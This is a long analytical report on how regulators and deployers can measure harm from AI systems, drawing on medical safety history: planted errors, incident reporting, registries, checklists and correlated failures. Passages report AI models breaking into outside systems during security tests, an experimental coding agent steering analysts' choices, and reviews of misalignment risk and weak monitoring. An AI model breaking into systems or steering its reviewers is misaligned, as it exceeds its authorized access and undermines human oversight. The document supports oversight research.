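Suppose a deployer has made 3,000 decisions without harming anyone. If its true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, the probability of such a record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the record does not rule out that rate. In general, after *n* decisions with no harm, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*.

Detecting a rise in a deployer's harm rate takes far more data. Suppose a regulator wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a doubled rate and is willing to falsely accuse only one sound deployer in a thousand. It needs data on enough decisions that a sound deployer would be expected to cause roughly 22 harms. Rarer harms therefore require data on more decisions.

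| Normal rate of harm | Decisions needed | Time at 300 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22,500 | 11 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 225,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,250,000 | 20 years |

A deployer with a doubled rate would have harmed about 45 people by the end of this period. A clinic that makes 20 decisions a day would need about 31 years to make 225,000, and it would probably have replaced its software many times by then.

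Deployers can pool their records to help find faults in the program they share. Pooling would not reveal that one of 50 deployers had stopped checking the program's output, because results from the other 49 would dilute that deployer's results.

Another way round the problem is to divide the harm into steps that are individually common enough to measure. For a system whose outputs people review,

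rate of harm = *e* × *m* × *h*,

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers miss, and *h* the share of missed errors that harm someone. If these are 2, 10 and 5 per cent, the result is 1 in 10,000. Suppose overworked reviewers begin to miss 20 per cent of errors, so that the rate of harm doubles. Noticing this from recorded harms takes some 225,000 decisions. With about 200 planted errors, the deployer could notice it with the same reliability.

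### Planted errors

Airports have long tested their security screeners with software that adds fake images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags, then immediately shows a message that the image was a test. This measures how often each screener catches the fake images during ordinary work, but it doesn't test the rest of the checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

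American medical laboratories face a similar examination. For most types of test they run, an outside body sends them five samples three times a year, and they generally have to get at least four of each five right. Every laboratory in a programme analyses comparable samples, so differences between their patients don't affect the comparison. But staff know which samples came from the outside body and may take more care with them, although the rules require them to treat these samples like any others.

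A deployer should therefore mix planted errors into ordinary work sparingly and without announcing them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers who meet a planted error every few minutes may likewise catch a larger share of errors than they normally would. Planting 200 errors at a rate of one per 100 outputs would take 20,000 outputs, or about ten weeks at 300 outputs a day.

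A recent trial of coding agents comes close to a seeded-error test. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check would replace this default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a commentary on the announcement by the software vendor Unless, reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. Still, a deployer whose policy requires a human to approve every action could have a catch rate as low as 13.6 per cent, and would need a test to find out.

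A deployer cannot test reviewers by planting a wrong answer when a decision has no single right one. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a coding agent that the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one of two options. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. A deployer could run the same experiment with decisions for which either option is acceptable. If reviewers nearly always agree with whichever option the system favours, their approval is not an independent check.

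Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and they don't show what happens to people after a mistake gets through. A planted error could also escape into real use, so the software has to remove each one before anybody acts on it. The results are worth little if the manager whose department is being tested also holds the list of planted errors.

### Near misses, complaints and inspections

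Near misses are useful because they can show where a process is weak and are much more common than injuries. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence, and those who report promptly receive some protection from penalties. A nurse who notices that an AI program has mixed up two patients' records could report it in the same way, before anyone receives the wrong drug. Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi (2014), in *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, sorted death reports from a national incident database to look for patterns in what had gone wrong.

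Incident reports cannot show how often things go wrong, because staff do not report many incidents. The inspector general of the US health department concluded in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients in hospital. Many staff did not recognize what had happened as something to report.

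A high number of reports can even be a good sign. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, compared drug errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership recorded more. She attributed this to nurses there feeling safe enough to admit mistakes.

Suppose deployer E harms 20 people in a year and records 16 of them, while deployer F harms 60 and records six. A table of recorded harms would make E look nearly three times as dangerous as F. To correct this, outside reviewers could examine a random sample of finished cases at each deployer. If they found ten harms in each sample, and staff had already recorded eight of E's but only one of F's, they could estimate that E records about 80 per cent of its harms and F about 10 per cent. The estimated true totals would then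 be about 20 for E (16/0.8) and 60 for F (6/0.1). These estimates are rough because each sample contains only ten harms, but they rank the two deployers correctly.

The number of incidents an organization reports depends on how thoroughly it searches for them, and one that never searches may report none. For example, on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. One of them contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

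Complaints depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong and whom to tell. None of the Australian financial firms in ASIC's review appeared to have a specific way to contest an AI system's output, so a low number of complaints there would be weak evidence of safety. Still, one well-informed complaint should be enough to start an inquiry, even if the statistics look normal. In Hyde, a taxi driver had noticed how many of his elderly customers died under Shipman's care, and an undertaker's family had noticed too.

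Inspectors can discover things that reporting forms don't cover, but an organization that expects them can prepare. *Accounting for failure* quotes an informant on English hospitals that gave inspectors special treatment and sent staff "who are a bit smelly" home for the day. The regulator responded with unannounced visits. Deployers can also prepare for a visit, for example by putting their best reviewers on duty, but a year of logs is harder to fake. An inspector who picks 50 past decisions at random and asks for the full record of each will probably learn more than one who watches people work.

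### Who holds the records on AI

The best-known public collection of AI failures, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports. It is a good source of examples of what can go wrong, but it can't be used to rank deployers, because journalists write about famous companies and dramatic events, and the database doesn't record how many decisions each deployer made without trouble. *Prospective review of 30-day morbidity and mortality in a paediatric neurosurgical unit* makes the same point about surgeons' records, which need to include how often an event could have occurred.

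European regulators will eventually receive more systematic reports. Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system will have to tell the national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. A deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the developer and the authority immediately. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

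An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In practice, the duties to report incidents involving these systems will begin on the same dates. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission. None of these duties covers near misses or the number of harmless decisions, so regulators will not be able to calculate incident rates from the reports alone.

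A shared registry can supply the missing denominator. Hospitals send their AI programs' results to the American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, along with details such as the type of scanner. The registry compares each program's finding with the radiologist's report, so a hospital can see whether its program agrees with its radiologists less often than the same program does elsewhere. But if radiologists defer to the program, the two will agree even when both are wrong. Taking part is also voluntary, as it was for the children's heart surgery register when babies were dying at Bristol, so the hospitals with the weakest oversight are probably missing.

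Developers hold the largest records because many AI systems run on their computers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let the agent take every action without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. A regulator who saw only this figure might conclude that people become careless with experience.

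But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, against 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That may be right, though they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as small. Users supplied a correction or missing technical information in only about a third of interruptions, and others had mundane causes, such as the agent being slow. The interruption rate is therefore a poor guide to how many errors users catch, but it does show that the approval rate alone is a misleading measure of oversight.

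The study also shows the limits of what a developer can see. Outside Claude Code, Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. It could not always tell a real financial trade from a simulated one, or see whether a person checked the agent's work later. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions it sampled, and regards this as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A bank that uses the model knows whether the trade went through and whether a customer lost money. Somebody has to join the developer's records with the bank's to connect an agent's actions with their consequences.

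### Public evidence and inside evidence

Organizations usually choose what outsiders see. METR's work on Anthropic in late 2026 is a rare chance to compare a public account with the evidence behind it. Anthropic is a developer that also uses its own models extensively, but a bank or hospital could leave similar gaps in its public account.

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. METR received the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic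 had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public version could therefore have agreed with METR that the risk was low and still overestimated the monitoring.

This review relied on the internal report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. For a second review, METR had access to much more of the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but said the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other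 developers move faster. Much of the evidence was also ambiguous, so even full access did not settle every question.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. A deployer's inspectors should have at least that right, since trade secrets and patients' privacy will often prevent full publication. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further and proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

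Access is of limited use without agreement on what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies when they do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could check. Deployers have the same problem, but theirs is easier to solve, because the rate at which a hospital's reviewers catch planted errors, for example, is much simpler to define than the risk that a future model might try to escape human control.

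### A minimum dataset

The dataset below is an untested proposal that applies lessons from medicine to gaps in AI records. The deployer would record each decision on one line and send monthly totals to a regulator or registry. Inspectors could then ask for the full records of a random sample.

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| System, version and date of every change | Separates the vendor's faults from the deployer's, and shows whether harms rose after an update |
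| What the output is used for | Determines which safeguards the deployer needs |
| Number of decisions, by risk class | Without it, nobody can calculate a rate or the expected harms |
| Facts that put each case in its risk class, as known when it arrived | Lets an auditor catch a deployer that relabels easy cases as risky |
| The system's output and the final decision | Shows how often people change the output, and in which direction |
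| Reviewer's code and time spent | Reveals two-second approvals, and whether one exhausted person accounts for most of the misses |
| Latest local test, with its date, number of cases, method and result | The word "tested" could describe a sepsis model scoring 0.87 or 0.47, depending on the cut-off time |
| Planted errors, by type, and the number caught | Measures human review even where harms are too rare to count |
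| Harms, with severity and how the deployer learned of each | Shows whether staff find the harms themselves or hear of them from the victims |
| Near misses | Point to weak steps before anyone gets hurt, and a sudden drop may mean that staff have stopped reporting |
| Complaints and appeals received and upheld, and whether people knew that AI was involved | An upheld appeal is a confirmed error, but silence means little if nobody knew there was anything to contest |
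| Results of a random audit of finished cases, including how many harms staff had already recorded | Allows a regulator to correct for how hard each deployer looks |
| Action taken on each problem, with a name and a date | Bristol had the figures for years, but nobody had to respond to them |
| A code for every blank, meaning "not done", "not known" or "not applicable" | Blank fields in the US federal inventory left the share of high-impact uses with established testing anywhere between 10 and 82 per cent |

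A regulator should not add the fields together into one score, which is what the CQC did with its 150 indicators. With a single score, a deployer whose reviewers miss half of the planted errors could make up for it by answering complaints quickly.

Small deployers may not be able to record all 14 fields, so they should start with the number of decisions, the planted errors and the random audit. Most software can count decisions automatically. Several clinics could share one set of planted errors and audit each other's cases, which would also give each an outside reviewer. The reviewers' times and codes can wait. Near misses can wait too, unless the clinic already has a system for reporting them.

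## What standard practice did for safety in medicine

Good records would show a regulator which deployers depart from common practice, but not whether people would be safer if those deployers followed it. Medicine offers some evidence, because hospitals have repeatedly standardized a practice and researchers have then measured the effects on patients. Some of these standards probably saved many lives, some made no measurable difference, and at least one was deadlier than what it replaced.

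### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care staff often put a tube, called a central venous catheter, into a large vein to give drugs or take measurements, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Peter Pronovost and colleagues asked intensive care units, most of them in Michigan, to follow five practices: wash hands, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, prefer a vein under the collarbone, and remove unneeded catheters. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reports that the average infection rate in 103 units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

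The study had no comparison group, so infections might have been falling anyway. Later research suggests that the effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomized trial outside Michigan in which infections fell faster than the general trend at hospitals using the programme. It also cites a comparison of 95 participating hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more at participating hospitals, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

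England copied the programme in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011 and called it Matching Michigan. The infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48, almost exactly Michigan's final figure. But the units joined in four groups, and those still waiting to join improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same pace. In a simple before-and-after study, the programme would have appeared responsible for the whole fall. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

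Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 17 of the participating units to find out why the programme had added so little. One unit transformed its practice, five used the programme to strengthen what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. The government had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, so many staff thought they had already solved the problem, and in one unit somebody replaced "Matching" with "Exceeding" on the programme's file.

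Only two of the 17 units consistently went through the checklist while inserting a catheter, as intended, yet hand-washing and skin-cleaning were good nearly everywhere. The practices therefore seem to matter more than the programme that promotes them. Measurement made a difference in the unit that transformed itself, where staff were shocked to discover a high infection rate. Elsewhere, some staff dismissed high rates as bad data, and others took low rates as proof that nothing needed to change, even where the counting was unreliable.

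### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compares 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

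Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after the checklist was introduced. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed.

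The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, though not by half. The margin of error runs from a fall of 20 per cent in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent. If the observed difference is real, the checklist prevented about one death per 1,700 operations, which would be well worth a few minutes of a surgeon's time. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because about 60 per cent went home the same day.

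Haynes and Gawande blame the way Ontario introduced the checklist. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate with Urbach and Justin Dimick, they point to Scotland, where the checklist was part of a carefully supported national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths there fell by 36.6 per cent in relative terms, with no such fall among patients who did not have surgery. That comparison makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, though it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

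The evidence from South Carolina is more ambiguous. Deaths fell by 22 per cent at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but Urbach and Dimick note that introducing checklists had no overall effect on deaths in the state. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better run than those that drop out. Haynes and Gawande accept that such studies may partly identify hospitals that were ready to improve, but reply that motivated teams still need tools. The only randomized trial the two sides discuss, conducted in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Urbach and Dimick object that it left out patients whose teams had not followed the checklist.

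Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical safety checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations from mid-2010, but such reports can overstate what staff did in the operating room. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) compared records with video of 212 procedures at one hospital. Staff had recorded 95.5 per cent of the items for the pause just before the procedure as complete, but the video showed that only 46.8 per cent were. *Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot?* found higher observed compliance. Its video of 45 gynaecological operations showed full compliance at the first two stages and 80 per cent at the last.

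Most studies of the surgical safety checklist cannot show whether poor use explains poor results. Only 38 per cent of the 300 studies in *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) report anything about how teams completed the list. Those that do show a clearer benefit for communication and safety culture than for patients' survival. Even Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using the checklist for teamwork, so they mainly dispute the claim that it halves deaths.

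### Tight control of blood sugar

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar. In 2001 a trial at one hospital in Leuven, Belgium, compared ordinary treatment with enough insulin to hold blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, roughly the fasting level of a healthy person. Among the 1,548 surgical patients in the trial, 4.6 per cent of those given the insulin treatment died in intensive care, compared with 8.0 per cent of those given ordinary treatment. NEJM Journal Watch reports that critical care organizations then pushed for tight control of blood sugar in both surgical and medical units, although the trial had covered only surgical patients. Campaigns to improve care also included it in their "bundles", sets of practices for staff to carry out together, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine.

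The same Leuven researchers could not reproduce the result in their medical unit in 2006. A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, followed. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) reports that 27.5 per cent of patients under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9 per cent of those whose doctors aimed only to keep blood sugar at or below 180. That is one extra death for about every 38 patients under tight control, and with 6,104 patients in the trial, chance is an unlikely explanation. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8 per cent of the tight-control group and 0.5 per cent of the other.

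Tight control also took nursing time. The Society of Hospital Medicine quotes an intensive care director in San Francisco who found that each blood-sugar measurement took a nurse seven minutes. Hourly measurements would take nearly three hours a day for each patient. A standard can therefore harm patients indirectly by taking staff away from more useful work, and a trial that measures only insulin's effects in well-staffed units could miss this.

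### Beta blockers and the estimate of 800,000 deaths

Surgery strains the heart, so doctors hoped that beta blockers, which slow it, would prevent heart attacks. In 1999 the Dutch cardiologist Don Poldermans and colleagues published DECREASE, a trial of 112 high-risk patients. Of those who had ordinary care, 34 per cent died of heart problems or had a heart attack, compared with 3.4 per cent of those who also took a beta blocker.

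In 2008 POISE, a trial of 8,351 patients, found that a beta blocker reduced heart attacks from 5.7 to 4.2 per cent, but strokes rose from 0.5 to 1.0 per cent and deaths from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent. The following year the European Society of Cardiology nevertheless recommended beta blockers for some surgical patients, in a guideline written by a committee that Poldermans chaired. The guideline's defenders reasonably pointed out that POISE had started patients on a high dose hours before surgery, while the guideline advised a low dose that doctors would adjust over days or weeks.

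In 2011 Poldermans's university dismissed him for scientific misconduct, and its investigators found serious faults in the data behind several of his studies. He acknowledged mistakes but said they were unintentional. Sonia Bouri, Darrel Francis and colleagues then pooled the nine trials that remained trustworthy and found that starting a beta blocker before surgery raised deaths by 27 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1 to 60 per cent.

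In January 2014 Francis and Graham Cole estimated that the guideline might have caused as many as 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The European Heart Journal published their article online but soon removed it, saying that it needed peer review. The figure has circulated ever since. The guideline may have caused a great many deaths, but nobody knows how many, and the evidence for the estimate is much weaker than the evidence that the guideline was mistaken. The estimate relies on the 27 per cent increase in deaths; if the true increase were 1 per cent, the same calculation would give about 30,000. It also depends on how many patients took the drug because of the guideline, which is far harder to establish than how many had surgery. POISE supplied most of the patients in the pooled trials, so the objection about its dose also applies to the estimate.

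### The early sepsis protocol

In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues published a trial, run at one Detroit hospital, of a six-hour protocol for the early treatment of sepsis in emergency patients. Doctors placed a catheter near the heart and used fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to reach set targets for blood pressure and for oxygen in the blood. The death rate was 16 percentage points lower than under ordinary care. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort by medical societies, added the protocol to its guidelines in 2004. Three larger trials tested it a decade later.

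| Trial | Patients | Deaths with the protocol | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, one US hospital, 2001 | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% |
| ProCESS, United States, 2014 | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE, mainly Australia and New Zealand, 2014 | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe, England, 2015 | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

The trials counted deaths over different periods, and ProCESS included a third group with a simpler protocol, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. None of the later trials found a significant difference.

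The later trials do not prove that Rivers was wrong in 2001. By 2014, emergency departments recognized sepsis sooner and gave antibiotics and fluids early without being told to, partly because of the campaign. Usual care may have already included the useful part of the protocol, so that the trials tested only the catheter and the targets. This would resemble what happened with catheter infections in England, where units had improved before the programme reached them. Alternatively, the first trial may have greatly overstated the benefit. Both explanations may be true, and the three later trials cannot separate them because none of their patients received the usual care of 2001.

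### Why some standards worked

The five catheter practices each had evidence behind them before anyone combined them into a programme. Tight blood-sugar control, beta blockers and the sepsis protocol were appealing in large part because each had shown a huge effect in one hospital or in about a hundred patients. Such effects usually shrink when somebody repeats the trial, much as small hospitals' perfect surgical records did not last. A regulator who hears that a safeguard cut AI errors by 90 per cent at one bank should expect a smaller reduction at another bank.

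The effect of a medical practice can also depend on the patient. Hand-washing by doctors harms hardly any patients, but insulin can help or harm depending on a patient's condition and other treatment. The Leuven patients received a lot of sugar through their veins, unlike many patients elsewhere. EE+ POEM Archive's *Tight glucose control does not decrease ICU care or deaths* (2025) summarizes a later trial in which tight control brought no benefit to patients who were not being fed by vein. A rule that a person must review every AI output is more like insulin than hand-washing, because reviewers remove errors in some settings and add them in others.

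The checklist had a promising first study and was unlikely to hurt anyone, but its results varied with how staff used it. Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and the reported rates were soon close to 100 percent. A regulator that asked deployers what share of outputs a person had reviewed would probably get similarly high figures, which is one more reason to ask for results on planted errors instead.

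### How quickly hospitals dropped a bad standard

A mistaken standard does less damage if hospitals can drop it quickly. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015) examined how American intensive care units responded to the two main blood-sugar trials in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units*. Their data covered 113 units in 56 hospitals from 2001 to 2012, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence based literature*.

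The American College of Physicians (2015) reports that 17.2 per cent of patients had blood sugar in the tight range on their first day before the Leuven trial. After the trial, the share rose by 1.7 per cent a quarter. It did not fall after the NICE-SUGAR trial showed that tight control was harmful. In his thesis, *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* (2015), Niven observes that practice changed less after the more rigorous trial than after the weaker one.

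The measure may exaggerate doctors' resistance to change. Many patients were in the tight range before anyone recommended it, presumably because their blood sugar was normal, and a trial would not have changed that. Episodes of low blood sugar fell by 22 per cent in the quarter after NICE-SUGAR, which suggests that some doctors became more cautious with insulin. Still, if hospitals had abandoned the practice outright, the share of patients in the tight range should have fallen at least somewhat.

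*ISICEM18 Keep Calm and Stop What You're Doing* (2018) reports that Hayley Gershengorn, an intensive care specialist, told a 2018 conference that dropping a practice is slow because it "means admitting we were wrong before". Institutions add their own delays. The European society did not replace its beta-blocker guideline until August 2014, nearly three years after Poldermans's dismissal. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign revised its bundle within weeks of the third trial, but by then the protocol had been in its guidelines for 11 years, and the trials could have been run sooner.

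Standards for AI may need replacing more often than medical ones, because AI systems change faster than the human body and an upgrade can make a helpful review step harmful. Standard-setters could give each standard an expiry date, so that it lapses unless new evidence supports it, and could specify in advance what result would lead them to suspend it.

### A protocol that doctors may depart from

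Intermountain Healthcare, a non-profit hospital group based in Utah, found a course between a fixed rule and leaving every doctor to decide alone. In the late 1980s Alan Morris, a lung specialist at its LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, was treating acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which fluid fills the lungs and the patient needs a ventilator. Doctors set ventilators very differently, and often no evidence showed who was right. His group wrote a detailed protocol anyway. Brent James, who led Intermountain's work on quality, later spread the approach to other conditions. It works as follows:

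1. A group of clinicians writes a protocol, using evidence where it exists and agreement where it does not.
2. The hospital builds the protocol into ordinary work, for example through bedside software, so that following it takes no extra effort.
3. Clinicians depart from it whenever they think a patient needs something else, and the system records each departure.
4. The group reviews the departures alongside the patients' results, and revises the protocol.

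If the review shows that many doctors depart from the protocol at the same step, the protocol is probably wrong there, but if one doctor departs far more often than colleagues with similar patients, that doctor's habits are the more likely cause. *Addressing unwarranted variation* (Love and Ehrenberg, 2014) describes the general idea as a "shared baseline" against which an organization can classify each variation as warranted or not. This works even if the protocol is wrong at first, because its initial purpose is to make differences visible.

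Brent James and Lucy Savitz reported in 2011 that survival among Intermountain's most severely ill lung patients had risen from 9.5 to 44 per cent, while the cost of care fell by a quarter. In another Intermountain programme, doctors reduced early inductions without a medical reason from 28 per cent of elective deliveries to below 3 per cent within six years.

The survival figure is much less reliable than it looks, because the lower number comes from similar patients in the 1970s, and intensive care had improved in many other ways since then. Morris's randomized trial, published in 1994, compared ordinary ventilation with a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body. Survival was 42 per cent with ordinary ventilation and 33 per cent with the machine, but both groups used protocols, so the trial could not show what the protocols contributed.

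A later trial tested the ventilator protocol itself on 200 patients at ten American hospitals. Staff followed 94 per cent of the computer's instructions. Patients in the protocol group had fewer lung injuries from overstretching, but their survival was not significantly better. The trial was small enough to miss a moderate benefit, though it would probably have detected an improvement as large as the one from 9.5 to 44 per cent. The figures on births are firmer, but they mostly show that doctors came to follow a sound rule and provide little evidence about the value of recording departures.

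Research on electronic records for reducing variation has similar gaps. *The Role of Electronic Medical Records in Reducing Unwarranted Clinical Variation* found 36 studies, of which 30 reported good results. Only half measured variation, and only one assigned the new tool at random. A hospital's average may move closer to a guideline while its doctors differ as much as before, so these studies need to measure both the average and the variation.

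The same approach to AI would let hospitals share a default without requiring all of them to use it. Suppose 40 hospitals adopt a threshold of 5 per cent for the same deterioration alert. Southfield, which has half as many nurses at night, raises its night threshold to 10 per cent and records the reason, the date and the number of deteriorating patients it then misses. If 30 of the 40 hospitals do the same, the shared default is probably wrong for nights.

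The records alone would not show whether a departure was safe. Hospitals that raise the threshold at night are short of nurses, so their patients might do worse at any threshold. Surgeons who complete every item of a checklist also differ from those who don't in ways that could affect their patients' results. If a group of hospitals cannot tell which of two thresholds is better, it could assign the thresholds at random and compare the results. This would produce evidence that neither a fixed rule nor 40 separate decisions can provide.

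The method also depends on people giving real reasons. If "clinical judgement" is the first option in the software's menu, staff will probably choose it for most departures, and those who fear blame or a lawsuit may follow the protocol when they should not. A few safeguards should allow no departures, such as making sure that an alert reaches someone who can act on it. No study appears to have tried recorded departures among AI deployers, but a small trial would take little work, because the software already stores the threshold and would only need to add the reason.

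## Shared failures and lost learning when deployers use the same safeguards

If 40 hospitals adopt the same alert threshold and check their alerts in the same way, a flaw in the threshold or the checks affects patients at all 40. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards or organizations fail together because they share a weakness. The hospitals also lose the chance to find out whether another threshold would work better, because none of them uses a different one. Both problems can arise even if the shared practice was the best choice for each hospital considered alone.

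### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose two people at a bank check every loan decision its software makes, and each misses 5 per cent of the software's errors. If their misses are unrelated, 0.25 per cent of the errors (5 per cent of 5 per cent) will get past both of them. But if they learned the job from the same manual, or both struggle with self-employed applicants, they will tend to miss the same errors.

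Let *p* be the share of errors that each person misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same errors. Once the first person has missed an error, the probability that the second also misses it is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by *p* gives

share missed by both = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation | Second person misses what the first missed | Both miss, if *p* = 5% |
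|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |

With a correlation of 0.5, about ten times as many errors get past both people as the bank would expect from multiplying the two rates.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula for checks that differ in quality. If the two checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, both miss

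*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A more independent check is therefore not always better. Suppose the bank replaces its second checker with someone from another department. This halves the correlation between the two checkers' misses to 0.25, but the new checker misses 20 per cent of errors. The share of errors that both people miss rises from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent.

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first is likely to repeat its mistakes, as the radiologists did when they saw wrong suggestions. Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the output should make their mistakes less correlated with the software's, though it takes more of their time.

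### A hundred deployers with one weakness

Suppose each of 100 deployers has a 1 per cent chance each year that its safeguards fail badly. On average, one deployer's safeguards will fail each year, whether the failures are unrelated or all come from one shared weakness. If they are unrelated, nearly every year will have three or fewer failures, but if they all come from one weakness, most years will have none and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 100 fail together.

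| In a given year | Unrelated failures | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no deployer fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

A regulator who watched the second group for ten years would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that its safeguards were excellent. In the first group, the regulator would probably see about ten failures and could learn from each.

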